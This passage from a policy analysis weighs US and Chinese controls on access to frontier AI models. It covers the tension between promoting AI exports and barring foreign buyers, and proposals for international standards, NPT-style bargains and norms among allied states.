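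China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export without a licence. In 2020 it added the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses, which gave the Chinese government a say in any sale of TikTok's American business. China could restrict exports of model weights in a similar way. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that it might withhold future models, for instance if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese targets. A buyer who had stored the current weights as a fallback would still have them, but they would slowly become obsolete.

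At present, Beijing has commercial and diplomatic reasons to allow the open release of Chinese models. RUSI thinks American restrictions may give China an opportunity to gain soft power, because its open models fill the gap those restrictions leave.

### Promoting exports and stopping them

The American government also wants foreigners to build on American technology. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to promote AI exports. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, cloud services, models, security and applications, and the government supports the packages it chooses with diplomacy and finance. The stated aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Less than a year later, the department barred all foreigners from accessing two of the best American models.

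The two policies can coexist. A government can sell fighter jets to its allies and still refuse to sell its newest jet, and the order requires the packages to comply with export controls. But an ally that buys a jet can usually fly it for some time without further permission, whereas a ministry that buys access to a model needs that access every day. If the US government withdrew the model from such a package, the ministry could keep the chips and run Qwen, a Chinese model, on them, and American finance would have helped to spread it.

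Whether denying foreign buyers access strengthens the United States depends on the buyer and the model. The case for denying China the newest models is reasonably good. While it lacks access, China can't use them for attacks, and its developers can't easily train their own models on the answers. The French council, which dislikes the policy, accepts that this kind of training, called distillation, helped Chinese laboratories catch up.

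Others reply that buyers will go to rivals. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expects countries that fear an American cut-off to turn to Chinese products. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* explains why this could matter more than a lead in capability. Adoption decides a race between platforms, because developers build tools for the system that most people use, whereas secrecy and denial decide an arms race.

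The evidence for this reply is mixed so far. American closed models were losing share on OpenRouter long before June, apparently mostly because Chinese models were cheaper. Some of the governments most alarmed by the suspension have since adopted more American AI, including France, whose cybersecurity agency now works with OpenAI. They had little choice, because no Chinese company sold anything as good for that work, and a NATO member's agency would have been very unlikely to buy it anyway. But an effect of this kind would take years to appear, just as Galileo did not offer its first services until 2016.

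A buyer will leave if it has a good substitute, and otherwise will complain but stay. Denying access therefore hurts the United States most when it covers ordinary uses, which have many substitutes, or allies, who would have paid and posed little danger. The June order covered both. An order limited to unfiltered Mythos and to military and intelligence customers in rival states would have kept most of the security benefit while doing the United States much less harm.

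### Why nobody controls access internationally

Sam Altman called at the G7 for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing models and impartially analyze their risks. RUSI wants shared standards for access, so that each developer doesn't have to negotiate alone with a powerful government. It contrasts the secret American threshold for reviewing models with the EU's AI Act, which gives European officials published powers to inspect a model. Officials can use those powers to keep a model out of Europe, but not to make anyone supply it.

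The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* raises the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible model. That treaty promised help with civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. An AI equivalent might offer filtered models to countries that agree not to build or publish unfiltered ones. But copies of a file are much harder to count than uranium, and many countries would also be giving up the open-weight models that protect them from being cut off.

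China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that the United States could offer China tightly controlled access to Mythos in exchange for Chinese restraint. Each side would worry about going first, as the Soviet Union and the United States did over the Baruch Plan for nuclear energy. Chinese developers might learn from the model's answers if Washington opened access first, and Washington could still refuse access if Beijing first held back its own models. Perhaps the United States could start by sharing lists of flaws in software that both countries use, which would give away much less than access to the model.

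Relations between the two governments have also been poor. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* recounts that some Americans complained after earlier official talks that China had sent mostly diplomats and policy officials, who did not engage seriously with the risks of frontier models. The United States then left China out of a meeting of AI safety institutes, and under Trump the two governments mostly argued about chips. In September 2026, Axios reported that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Tech Policy Press sees such talks as a way out of the contest over models, but talks about accidents would not by themselves give the two governments shared control over who may use a model.

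The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their export controls on dual-use goods, isn't much help either. It works by consensus, so Russia, a member and a rival of the United States, can block a new control. China, the other main producer of frontier models besides the United States, isn't a member.

Woodward and Rogoyski more modestly propose norms among friendly states for keeping access open, with exemptions for defenders in an emergency. Compliance would be easy to monitor because customers notice at once when they lose access to a model. But the norms would mainly restrict the United States, because its allies have no frontier models that they could promise to keep supplying in return.
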